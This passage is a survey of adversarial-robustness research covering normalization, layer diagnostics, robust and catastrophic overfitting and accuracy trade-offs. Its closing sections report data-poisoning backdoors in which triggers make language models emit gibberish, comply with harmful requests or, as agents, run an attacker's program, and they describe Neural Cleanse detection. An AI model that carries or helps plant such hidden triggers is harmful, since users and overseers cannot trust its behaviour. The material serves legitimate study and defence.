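*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes the problem geometrically. The images a network would place in a category vary in far more independent directions than those a person would place there, so in an ordinary network nearly any photograph is close to every category. The mismatch remains very large even in highly robust networks, which may help explain why adversarial training has only partly solved the problem.

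### Batch normalization

A network's components can also make it more sensitive. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each internal feature to a standard size across a batch of examples. This makes training more stable, but earlier studies have linked it to lower robustness.

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, give a possible reason. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input that caused it. They prove that, for any number of layers m, some choice of weights makes this constant at least

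C × e^(γm)

where C and γ are positive numbers that don't depend on m. The constant can therefore grow exponentially with depth, even though none of the weight matrices in their construction enlarges its input.

A small change in the input can grow as it passes through a network because normalization rescales small values. Suppose a layer subtracts one feature from another and gets 0.1 for the first example in a batch of two and 0 for the second. The simplified normalization used by Soleymani and colleagues divides both values by the square root of the sum of their squares, giving 1 and 0. If a disturbance had changed the 0 to 0.01, normalization would have raised it to about 0.1, ten times as large. Later layers can enlarge the change again in the same way. Soleymani and colleagues also show that a network of this kind can have a comfortable margin and still change its answer after an exponentially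 small alteration.

This is a worst case. The measured ratio grew exponentially with depth on pairs of inputs built to exploit the weakness, but stayed almost flat on random pairs of nearby inputs.

They then trained small networks on MNIST and on pictures of clothing, with and without batch normalization but otherwise matched. The networks with batch normalization often stayed accurate under very weak noise, but once the noise passed a moderate level, their accuracy fell much more sharply than that of the networks without it, which tended to decline gradually. The contrast was clearest on MNIST. These tests used several kinds of random noise, not a worst-case search, so they don't measure how much batch normalization lowers robust accuracy.

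The theorem also does not closely match the experiments. It treats a whole batch as the input, with one example in each row, whereas the experiments examine the rows and columns of pixels in a single image. A deployed network also usually normalizes with fixed values saved from training. If the proposed mechanism is right, noise should do the most harm when it adds new patterns to an image's simple row-and-column structure. Independent noise on each pixel fits this prediction, but noise that shifts whole rows or columns adds few new patterns and often harmed the networks too.

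### Following a perturbation through the layers

Researchers can also trace where inside a network a small change becomes a wrong answer. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, did this with a CIFAR-10 classifier whose first layer has 16 channels, each responding to a different local pattern. They ran the network on a clean image, replaced a few channels with their values from the attacked image, and then ran the remaining layers. Replacing one particular set of three channels lowered accuracy by 98 percentage points, while most other sets of three had little effect. Replacing channels with larger weights tended to lower accuracy more, as expected from the linear account.

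In a language model, each layer updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Representation divergence measures how far a perturbation has moved these states. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, average the hidden states over all tokens at a layer and calculate

divergence = 1 − cos(clean state, perturbed state)

The result is 0 if the two states point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For the states (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the divergence is 0.04.

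Activation patching tests whether a divergence at a particular layer contributed to the error. The size of the divergence can't prove this, because the difference may have no effect on later layers. The researcher runs the model on the clean text and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the perturbed text and replaces the hidden state at one layer with the saved one. If the model then answers correctly, the difference at that layer contributed to the error.

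Labiosa and colleagues applied both methods to five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, mainly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They introduced typing errors, scanning errors, stray spaces, changes in letter case, and words or spellings that sound alike. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, divergence was high in the early layers and fell by 21% to 60% by the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, divergence started low and mostly grew with depth.

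More divergence did not mean more wrong answers. Under a separate set of typing errors, Llama-3-8B ended with about four to five times as much divergence as Phi-3.5 but kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers, compared with 60% to 72% for Phi-3.5.

The most divergent layers were also not the best ones to patch. Patching was reliable enough to interpret on only two of the five models, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, and it worked best in their early layers. Across the layers of these two models, divergence and recovery were negatively correlated (−0.72 to −0.88). However, neighbouring layers resemble one another, so each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. In Llama-3-8B, divergence also builds up with depth, and an early patch gives clean input to more of the later layers, which could produce part of the negative correlation.

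The team then tried to repair the models by training small sets of extra weights, called adapters, on perturbed problems. They added the adapters to a few layers at a time. The table shows the average percentage-point change in accuracy on perturbed problems for the three models with usable results.

| Position of the adapters | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five layers | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
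| Most harmful group of layers | −5.3 | −7.8 | −6.4 |
| Last group of layers | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

An adapter changes how the model handles every input, including clean text, and all later layers must work with the altered state. Patching disturbs the model less because it supplies the exact clean state for one input. The evidence does not consistently support Labiosa and colleagues' conclusion that the layers their diagnostics flagged are the worst places for a repair. In Phi-3.5, patching identified layers 1 to 8, but adapters there lowered the score by only about one point and did the most harm in a deeper group. In Qwen2.5-7B, adapters did the most harm in a group chosen by measuring weights and gradients, not by patching. The figures do support the more modest conclusion that neither high divergence nor successful patching identifies a good place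 for a repair.

### Where reworded problems go wrong

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) traced errors caused by changes that leave the text fluent. They made 677 pairs of GSM8K problems, replacing people's names in 341 and changing how numbers were written in 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip only when a correct answer became wrong, a narrower definition than the one usually used for flip rates.

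The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the hidden state at each layer, to find where the two versions diverge. They counted the divergence as starting at the first layer where the highest-scoring token differs. They also patched 60 flipped problems per model, copying in clean states only for the tokens that differed.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
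|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flips, changed names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, rewritten numbers | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| First divergent layer, flipped | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| First divergent layer, not flipped | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Flips corrected by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Flipped problems diverged about two layers earlier on average, but the layer of divergence predicts flips only weakly. It ranks a randomly chosen pair of flipped and unflipped problems correctly only 54% to 61% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. Han and colleagues also measured how often the difference between the two versions grew from one layer to the next. This measure predicted flips better in Mistral-7B, at 68%, but slightly worse in Qwen2.5-7B.

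The flip rates are surprisingly high compared with Labiosa and colleagues' results. Llama-3-8B kept nearly nine in ten of its correct answers when words contained typos, and "5 dollars" should be easier to read than a misspelt word. Han and colleagues asked the models to put each answer after a fixed marker, so some flips may come from a change in the answer's format rather than an arithmetic error.

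Han and colleagues interpret the patching results to mean that errors pass through a few layers in Llama-3-8B but spread widely in the other two models. The patching method also affects the results. Labiosa and colleagues corrected 67% of Qwen2.5-7B's failures by patching every layer at once.

Retraining layers 3 to 5 of Llama-3-8B corrected 25 of 222 flipped problems, whereas early adapters lowered accuracy. Both results can be true because Han and colleagues counted only problems the model had previously failed, while Labiosa and colleagues measured accuracy on all perturbed problems. A repair lowers overall accuracy if it spoils more correct answers than it fixes wrong ones.

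## How sensitivity develops during training

A network's sensitivity to small input changes shifts with every update to its weights, and its accuracy on clean inputs can keep rising while its robustness falls. Researchers track this by saving the network many times during training and testing each saved version on the same perturbed inputs. The most robust version often comes from partway through training, whether or not the developers train against attacks.

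### Robustness fading in ordinary training

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, studied image classifiers trained without any defence. They took versions of a ResNet-18 from different epochs (passes through the training data) and gave each version clean and corrupted copies of the same photographs. They compared the features, or internal values, that each part of the network computed for the two copies.

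One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two sets of features arrange the same images. It is 1 if images that lie close together in one set lie equally close together in the other, and it falls as corruption changes the arrangement. Another, estimated mutual information, indicates how much the corrupted features reveal about the clean ones.

In the shallow layers, nearest the input, both measures peaked early in training and then declined. CKA fell further under more severe corruption. The deeper layers showed no such decline. Yang and colleagues call the decline in the shallow layers "robustness fading".

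Retraining the deeper layers did not compensate for the decline. Yang and colleagues froze the shallow layers as they stood at an early, middle or late epoch, retrained the remaining layers, and measured how steeply the loss rose when they perturbed the inputs. The loss rose much more steeply with shallow layers from the late epoch than with those from the early one.

Two training methods aim to preserve the early state of the shallow layers. Early-Phase Stabilization stops updating these layers after an early epoch and trains the rest as usual. Asymmetric Weight Reversion trains the whole network for a while, resets the shallow layers to a saved early version, and continues with much smaller updates to those layers. For a ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with the first method and 43.1% with the second.

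These gains often come with lower accuracy on clean images. When Yang and colleagues added their methods to CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.9% to about 74.3%. The benefit was also small on real street scenes photographed in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The average score for labelling each pixel rose by 0.1 points in one network and 0.7 in another, and both networks did worse in rain.

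When Yang and colleagues varied the epoch at which they froze the shallow layers from 0 to 40, robustness to corruption declined slightly as the epoch got later. This result fits poorly with the idea of an early peak. Freezing at epoch 0 leaves the shallow layers with their random starting weights. If that works as well as freezing later, the benefit may come from preventing these layers from adapting closely to clean images, and they may not need to learn anything robust first.

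Sensitivity can also shift between filters within a layer during training. In *Fragility, Robustness, and Antifragility in Deep Neural Networks*, Pravin (2023) switched off the filters in a network's first layer one at a time and called a filter fragile if losing it caused an unusually large drop in accuracy. Some filters were fragile at every training stage Pravin examined, while others were fragile only at a particular stage. Adversarial attacks concentrated on the fragile filters.

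### Starting weights and stopping time

Robustness to deliberate attack can also rise and then fall during training. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, observed this in graph neural networks, which classify items partly by the links between them. After every epoch, they measured accuracy with and without attacks that add or delete links, using Cora and CiteSeer, two collections of documents linked by citations. Clean accuracy rose and then levelled off. Accuracy under attack also rose at first, but it began to fall while clean accuracy stayed level, so stopping training at the peak would have sacrificed little clean accuracy.

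They also proved a limit on how far an attack can move a network's output. For an ordinary network trained for t epochs, the limit is ε multiplied by one factor for each layer:

2ᵗ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W\*‖

Here ‖W₀‖ is the size of the layer's starting weights and ‖W\*‖ is the size of the weights that training is approaching. The upper bound grows with longer training and larger starting weights, but it can grow without the actual vulnerability growing. It is also very loose, because the factor 2ᵗ is about 10³⁰ after 100 epochs. A sharper version replaces the 2 with a number that is only slightly above 1 when the weight updates are small. If that number is 1.01, the factor after 100 epochs is about 2.7.

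The experiments are better evidence that starting weights matter. When Ennadir and colleagues drew the starting weights of graph networks from a wider distribution, attacks on 30% or 40% of the graph's links succeeded 5 to 15 percentage points more often. They also trained an ordinary network on MNIST, using several standard methods to choose the starting weights. Clean accuracy was similar across methods, but under an attack with a budget of 0.1, accuracy differed by about 60 percentage points between the best and worst. The graph networks had only two layers and MNIST is an easy task, so the effect could be much smaller in a large image classifier.

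### Training against an attack

Adversarial training tries to prevent this sensitivity by including the attack in the training procedure. It looks for weights w that solve

minimise over w: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

Researchers call this a min-max problem because an attacker looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss L the most for one training example (the maximum inside the brackets), while the developer chooses weights that keep these worst losses low (the minimum outside). In practice, for each batch of examples, the program attacks the examples using the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked examples.

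In the earlier FGSM example, the model s = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.2 changed its answer at the input (0.50, 0.40) under a budget of 0.03. Suppose repeated updates turn it into s = 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.9. The score at that input is now 0.20, and the worst change lowers it by 0.03 × (3 + 1) = 0.12 instead of 0.21, so the answer stays the same. The drop is smaller because the model relies less on x₂. If x₂ was useful for classifying other inputs, clean accuracy will have fallen.

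For a neural network, developers approximate the worst change to an input, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). A ten-step attack needs ten extra gradient calculations for every batch, so training takes about ten times as much computation. Developers can reduce the computation by starting with ordinary training and adding the attack later. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that this cut training computation by 8% to 25% and improved accuracy on unperturbed inputs, with similar or better robustness.

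### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving even after a network has fitted its training images almost perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this does not hold for robust accuracy, the accuracy on attacked test images, in adversarial training. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the network with ten-step PGD throughout. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the learning rate was first reduced at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images was still decreasing. They named this robust overfitting.

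It occurred on every data set they tried. The table gives robust accuracy at its peak and averaged over the last five epochs. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Data set and ℓ∞ budget | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the network saved when its robustness peaked. With early stopping, plain PGD training had a robust error of 43.2%. The published figure for TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly better, was 43.4%. When Rice and colleagues trained a TRADES network to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Much of the apparent progress in training methods had therefore come from stopping at a good moment. Rice and colleagues chose that moment using test images,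 which makes their results look slightly better than they should. A developer would need to choose it using separate validation images.

They also tried penalties on large weights, several ways of altering the training images, and networks of different sizes. None of these worked better on its own than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images produced more robust networks at some epochs, but the results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

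Researchers still disagree about what causes robust overfitting. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) attributes it to the learning rate and the shape of the loss. Reducing the learning rate makes the weights fluctuate less, which at first improves robust accuracy on both training and test images. But the loss becomes more sharply curved as training continues, so even small fluctuations in the weights increasingly reduce robust accuracy on test images.

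*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) offers an explanation for robust overfitting based on the fragile but predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. When an attack pushes a training image of a cat towards "dog", it adds faint patterns typical of dogs, but the label is still "cat". A network that memorises such images can learn to treat dog patterns as evidence for "cat", and will then mistake real dogs for cats. The evidence fits this account: the more often attacks made the network mistake one category for another on training images, the more the opposite mistake increased on test images as training went on. This happened even when the learning rate declined smoothly. Rice and colleagues also saw robust overfitting with smooth schedules, so it doesn't require a sudden drop in the learning rate.

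### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training takes much less computation if developers attack each batch with a single FGSM step instead of ten PGD steps. However, this can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks but still resists the single-step attack. Rice and colleagues distinguish this from robust overfitting, which develops gradually and also affects networks trained with PGD.

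Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a perturbation budget of 8/255, saving the weights every 100 batches. Robust accuracy collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in each of three runs. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

Pan also measured the cosine similarity between the directions in which the single-step attack and PGD moved each image. It fell from 0.82 to 0.00 over the same 100 batches. The single-step attack was now moving images in a direction unrelated to the one that causes errors, so the network was in effect training on clean images. That would explain why its clean accuracy improved.

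A weak test can miss the collapse completely. When Pan attacked the network with three PGD steps of 2/255, its measured robust accuracy rose to 86%, but a ten-step attack still broke it. This is gradient masking, which training produced unintentionally in this case. Pan found only one warning, a gradual fall in the cosine similarity from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Checks once per epoch did not detect the collapse reliably in advance.

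Alongside the current weights, Pan saved a running average of them, which the program updated after every batch:

new average = 0.9995 × old average + 0.0005 × current weights

The latest 100 batches make up only about 5% of this average, so it responds slowly to a sudden change. A network using the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout the collapse. To test these weights, Pan had to recalculate the network's batch normalization values from training images, because the network did no better than guessing with the old values.

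Having both sets of weights allowed Pan to examine the networks that lie between them. Interpolation mixes the two sets in a chosen proportion α:

w(α) = average + α × (current − average)

At α = 0 this gives the averaged network, and at α = 1 the current one. Pan did this for 12 pairs of saved weights, six from before the collapse and six from after it, recalculating the attack at each step. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every path. But on the paths from after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value, and the steepest part of the fall began at an α of 0.6 to 0.8.

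The training loss can stay almost level because it includes only errors found by the single-step attack, not those a longer search would find. Nothing in training then pushes the weights back towards the robust network. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes a similar failure in which the network comes to depend on "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that defeat the single-step attack without making the network robust in general. Lin links the start of the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, which are attacked training images that fail to mislead the network, and finds that suppressing them can prevent the collapse. Lin also argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve excessive memorising of particular training patterns.

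The images failed at different times. Pan attacked the same 1,000 validation images at each checkpoint, always from the same random start, and counted an image as lost once the attack had succeeded at three consecutive checkpoints. Of the images that were robust at the outset, 16% were lost at least 100 batches before the typical image. The median initial margin of these images was 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the others. In a second, independently trained network, the images failed in a partly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48. An image's margin therefore indicates roughly when it will fail, but Pan could not use margins to detect the collapse earlier.

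### Resetting to averaged weights

Pan's remedy is to replace the current weights with the averaged ones when a collapse begins. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy on the validation images under ten-step PGD. If the result is more than eight points below the best so far, the program resets the weights to the averaged ones. Pan chose eight because accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs but fell by at least 9.6 in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse.

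The reset has to happen at the right time. In one run, a threshold of eight points triggered it in time, and the network finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten, the same run reset one epoch later, after some of the damage had already affected the average, and the network finished with 7.94%.

Pan combined the reset with single-step training modified to penalise differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. Two of four runs collapsed to about 7.5% without the reset, while all four runs with it stayed robust and averaged 50.45%. Multi-step PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% but took about twice as long.

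Four runs are weak evidence that the reset prevents collapse, especially since the program reset the weights in only one of them. Another run had collapsed without the remedy and stayed robust with it, but no reset took place, so the difference was probably due to chance. Pan notes that even adding extra measurements can change which runs collapse, and calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The single run with two thresholds is more convincing because its weights were identical under both until the decision to reset.

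The remedy also depends on the averaged weights staying robust. Pan's theory is that the weights drift at random in directions that barely affect the training loss, so averaging cancels most of the movement. In plain FGSM training, however, the weights drift in a consistent direction, and their average eventually moves with them. Resetting did not fix that method, which finished with 38.34%. The theory therefore fits Pan's modified training better than the plain training in which Pan recorded the collapse. In another run, accuracy on attacked validation images stayed high while robustness on test images collapsed, so the check would not have triggered a reset.

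### The cost in clean accuracy

Developers usually report a robust network's clean and robust accuracy, but not how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 models on the RobustBench leaderboard. For 90 of them, Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinary network with the same architecture. The table gives the mean gap for those 90 and the most robust model in each category, which may not be one of the 90.

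| Data set and budget | Exact matches | Mean gap in clean accuracy | Best model, clean | Best model, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points | 75.13% | 44.78% |

For most of the other models, Bunzel used a related architecture as a stand-in, and at least one of these comparisons looks wrong. Bunzel reports a gap of 20.21 points for the best CIFAR-100 model, which implies that the ordinary network scored 95.34%. That is the stand-in's score on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A similar ordinary network scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap about 5.6 points. The comparisons that use the same architecture are more reliable, but they do not isolate the effect of adversarial training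 either, because the two networks may differ in their training data and other settings. For ImageNet, Bunzel also took the ordinary networks' accuracies from older training recipes, although newer ones score higher, which makes the gap look smaller.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack has risen from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 75.28% for the current leader at the same perturbation budget. All four leading models use *MeanSparse* (2024), a step added after adversarial training. For each internal feature, it calculates the average value over the training set and replaces any value close to that average with the average. This blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit and leaves larger ones in place. It also makes the gradient zero for the blocked values, as rounding did in the earlier example of gradient masking, so testing these models especially requires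 attacks designed around the defence.

Most of the rise from 44% came before that step. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and found that more computation, better synthetic training images, and a better balance between network size and data all helped, but its projections level off below 100%. People also misclassified many of the attacked images that its best network got wrong. Some changes within the 8/255 budget apparently alter a tiny CIFAR-10 image so much that the original label no longer fits, so no classifier should be expected to score 100%.

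In July 2026, Bunzel noted that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the leaderboard may leave out later progress. Pan's 50.45%, from November 2026, comes from a small network trained with little compute on the standard CIFAR-10 images, so it doesn't indicate a decline.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Theorists can construct data on which any robust classifier must be less accurate than the best non-robust one. Suppose the data has two categories, and one strong feature, which no attacker can alter, indicates the correct category 90% of the time. Each of 100 weak features averages +0.3 in one category and −0.3 in the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. A single weak feature indicates the correct category only 62% of the time, but the average of all 100 does so 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every weak feature by 0.6 can turn +0.3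 into −0.3 and make that average wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that must withstand this attack has to ignore the weak features and is limited to 90% accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general form of this result.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, outside one special case, adversarial training with any perturbation budget above zero lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. The result applies to a simplified version of the architecture behind language models, on data drawn from overlapping bell curves.

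Other theorists argue that the classifiers in such proofs are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, trace the debate to a problem devised by Tsipras and colleagues, in which no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust. Nakkiran later proved for a similar problem that every linear classifier satisfies

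robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive number γ. If the clean error is close to zero, the robust error must be close to 100%. Nakkiran took this as a limitation of linear classifiers, and suggested that a more complex one could be accurate and robust at once.

Morris and colleagues allow the classifier to draw any boundary between two categories. They compare the most robust boundary with that of the Bayes classifier, which always picks the more probable category and so has the highest possible clean accuracy. Under certain conditions on the data, they prove that the two classifiers' regions differ by a distance of at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the perturbation budget, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. The loss of accuracy therefore shrinks towards zero as the budget does, if the classifier is flexible enough.

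This is consistent with the example with 100 weak features, because the attacker's budget there, 0.6, is large compared with the 0.3 signal in each feature. The proof also offers little reassurance about real images, because its constant can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and for a finite training set the number of examples required grows exponentially with that number. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 inputs and a budget of 8/255, the required number of training examples would have thousands of digits.

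The dispute therefore depends on whether fragile patterns in real images carry information that robust patterns lack. If the strong feature in the example were right 100% of the time, ignoring the weak ones would not reduce accuracy. Some images may contain only fragile patterns. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model containing hard examples, whose useful signal is smaller than the attacker's budget. In this model, adversarial training on more hard examples raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

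For most photographs, though, people can name the object with or without a change of 8/255, so an accurate and robust way of classifying them must exist. Much of the gap that Bunzel measured probably comes from limited data, network size and training methods, and it has been shrinking. In 2019, robust ImageNet models averaged 25 points below the best ordinary model in clean accuracy, and by 2024 the difference was under 14 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the closest robust model trails the best ordinary one by 4.27 points. That model combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, which fits Nakkiran's suggestion that being both accurate and robust takes a more complex classifier.

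## Hidden triggers planted through training data

The sensitivity described so far arises unintentionally, but someone who can alter the training data can also create it on purpose, as in the earlier example of a network that misclassifies stop signs only when they carry a yellow sticky note. Researchers call this tampering "data poisoning" and the network's hidden response to the trigger, here the note, a "backdoor".

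*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, distinguishes a backdoor from an ordinary adversarial example in two ways. An adversarial change usually works only on the image it was made for, while a single trigger makes the model give the same wrong answer for almost any image. An adversarial attack also works on a model that nobody has tampered with, whereas someone has to plant a backdoor first. The first difference is not absolute, since researchers have found single perturbations that fool unpoisoned networks on many images. A trigger can also change pixels by far more than a budget of 8/255 allows, as a sticker on a road sign does.

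### What a poisoned model learns

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a small digit classifier on MNIST images. They added a small square to the bottom-right corner of 600 of these images and labelled them all "7", whatever digit they showed. The classifier got 98.86% of clean test digits right, slightly more than the 98.62% that a model trained without the altered images got right. When they added the square to the test digits, the classifier labelled 99.86% of them "7".

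The network has learned to treat the square as overwhelming evidence for "7". As an invented example, suppose a picture of an 8 produces logits of 9 for "8" and 2 for "7", a margin of 7. If the square adds 12 to the logit for "7", the margin becomes −5 and the answer changes to "7". Ordinary test digits have no square, so they get the same answers as before.

The two-input model used earlier shows how a model can be perfect on natural data and extremely fragile outside it. Add a third input that is zero in every natural example, as a corner pixel is in MNIST, and give it a large weight:

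s = 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 50x₃ + 0.2

At (0.50, 0.40, 0) the score is still 0.10, and the scores of all natural inputs stay the same. But raising x₃ to 0.01 lowers the score to −0.40 and flips the answer. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, made the same kind of change to a trained network that reads house numbers, altering its weights along directions in which natural images hardly vary. Its accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median ℓ2 change needed to fool it fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

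### How little poisoned data is enough

Tanay and colleagues then produced the same kind of weakness through training data alone. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to respond to a signal too faint for people to see, and varied the share of training images that contained it. The backdoor worked at 50%, 1% and 0.1% (50 images in a training set of 50,000), and became much less effective only at 0.01%. Even the models trained on 50% poisoned data averaged 94.9% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for an unpoisoned model.

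A percentage may be the wrong measure of how much poisoned data an attack on a language model needs, because larger models are trained on more text. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the text, attacking a large model would take an enormous number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether attackers need a fixed percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each run with three random seeds. Including some extra runs on more or less text, they trained 72 models.

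Souly and colleagues used poisoned training documents to make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is low for coherent text and high for random tokens, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

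The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

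Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviour would need more documents.

A follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that it does. Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run an attacker's program. In one 4-billion-parameter model with a rare string of characters as its trigger, poisoning 0.1% of the text produced the harmful command on 20.0% of test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the figure was 1.4%. Hu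 and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

Although 250 documents reliably produced gibberish, ten times as many had only a slight effect in Hu and colleagues' experiment, so 250 is not a general threshold. The exact figures are uncertain because the two lowest poisoning rates were each tested in only one run, and the lower rate gave the higher success rate. Every model was also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the required number of poisoned documents stays constant as training sets grow.

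Too many poisoned training examples can expose a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in how agents use software tools, found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. But when these outnumbered the benign ones, the agents showed the hidden behaviour even without the trigger, so an ordinary test could reveal it.

### Searching for an unusually small trigger

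Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct its trigger. A small patch is enough to make a poisoned classifier assign every image to the attacker's chosen category, while forcing every image into any other category should take a much larger change.

The method tests each category in turn. It searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all):

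x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

The search minimises the average loss for the chosen category over many clean images, plus a penalty on the sum of the mask's values. The penalty keeps the patch small, and the program adjusts the penalty's strength so that the network still assigns more than 99% of the patched images to the chosen category.

The program then compares the patch sizes across categories. It finds the median size and calculates how far each size is from it. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The test statistic is

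anomaly index = |size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the median absolute deviation (MAD) comparable to a standard deviation when the patch sizes follow a bell curve. A category with an unusually small patch and an index above 2 counts as infected.

Suppose the patches for ten digits have sizes of 12, 52, 55, 58, 60, 64, 66, 70, 74 and 80. The median is 62 and the MAD is 7.5. The smallest patch has an index of 50 ÷ 11.1, or about 4.5. No other index exceeds 1.7, so the program would flag only the digit with the smallest patch.

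Wang and colleagues tested six poisoned models that recognize digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. In four of the poisoned models, the recovered patch appeared in the same place as the original trigger. In the other two, it looked different and appeared elsewhere. Other researchers had planted those two backdoors by targeting particular neurons. One original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found a working patch with a mask size of 311.

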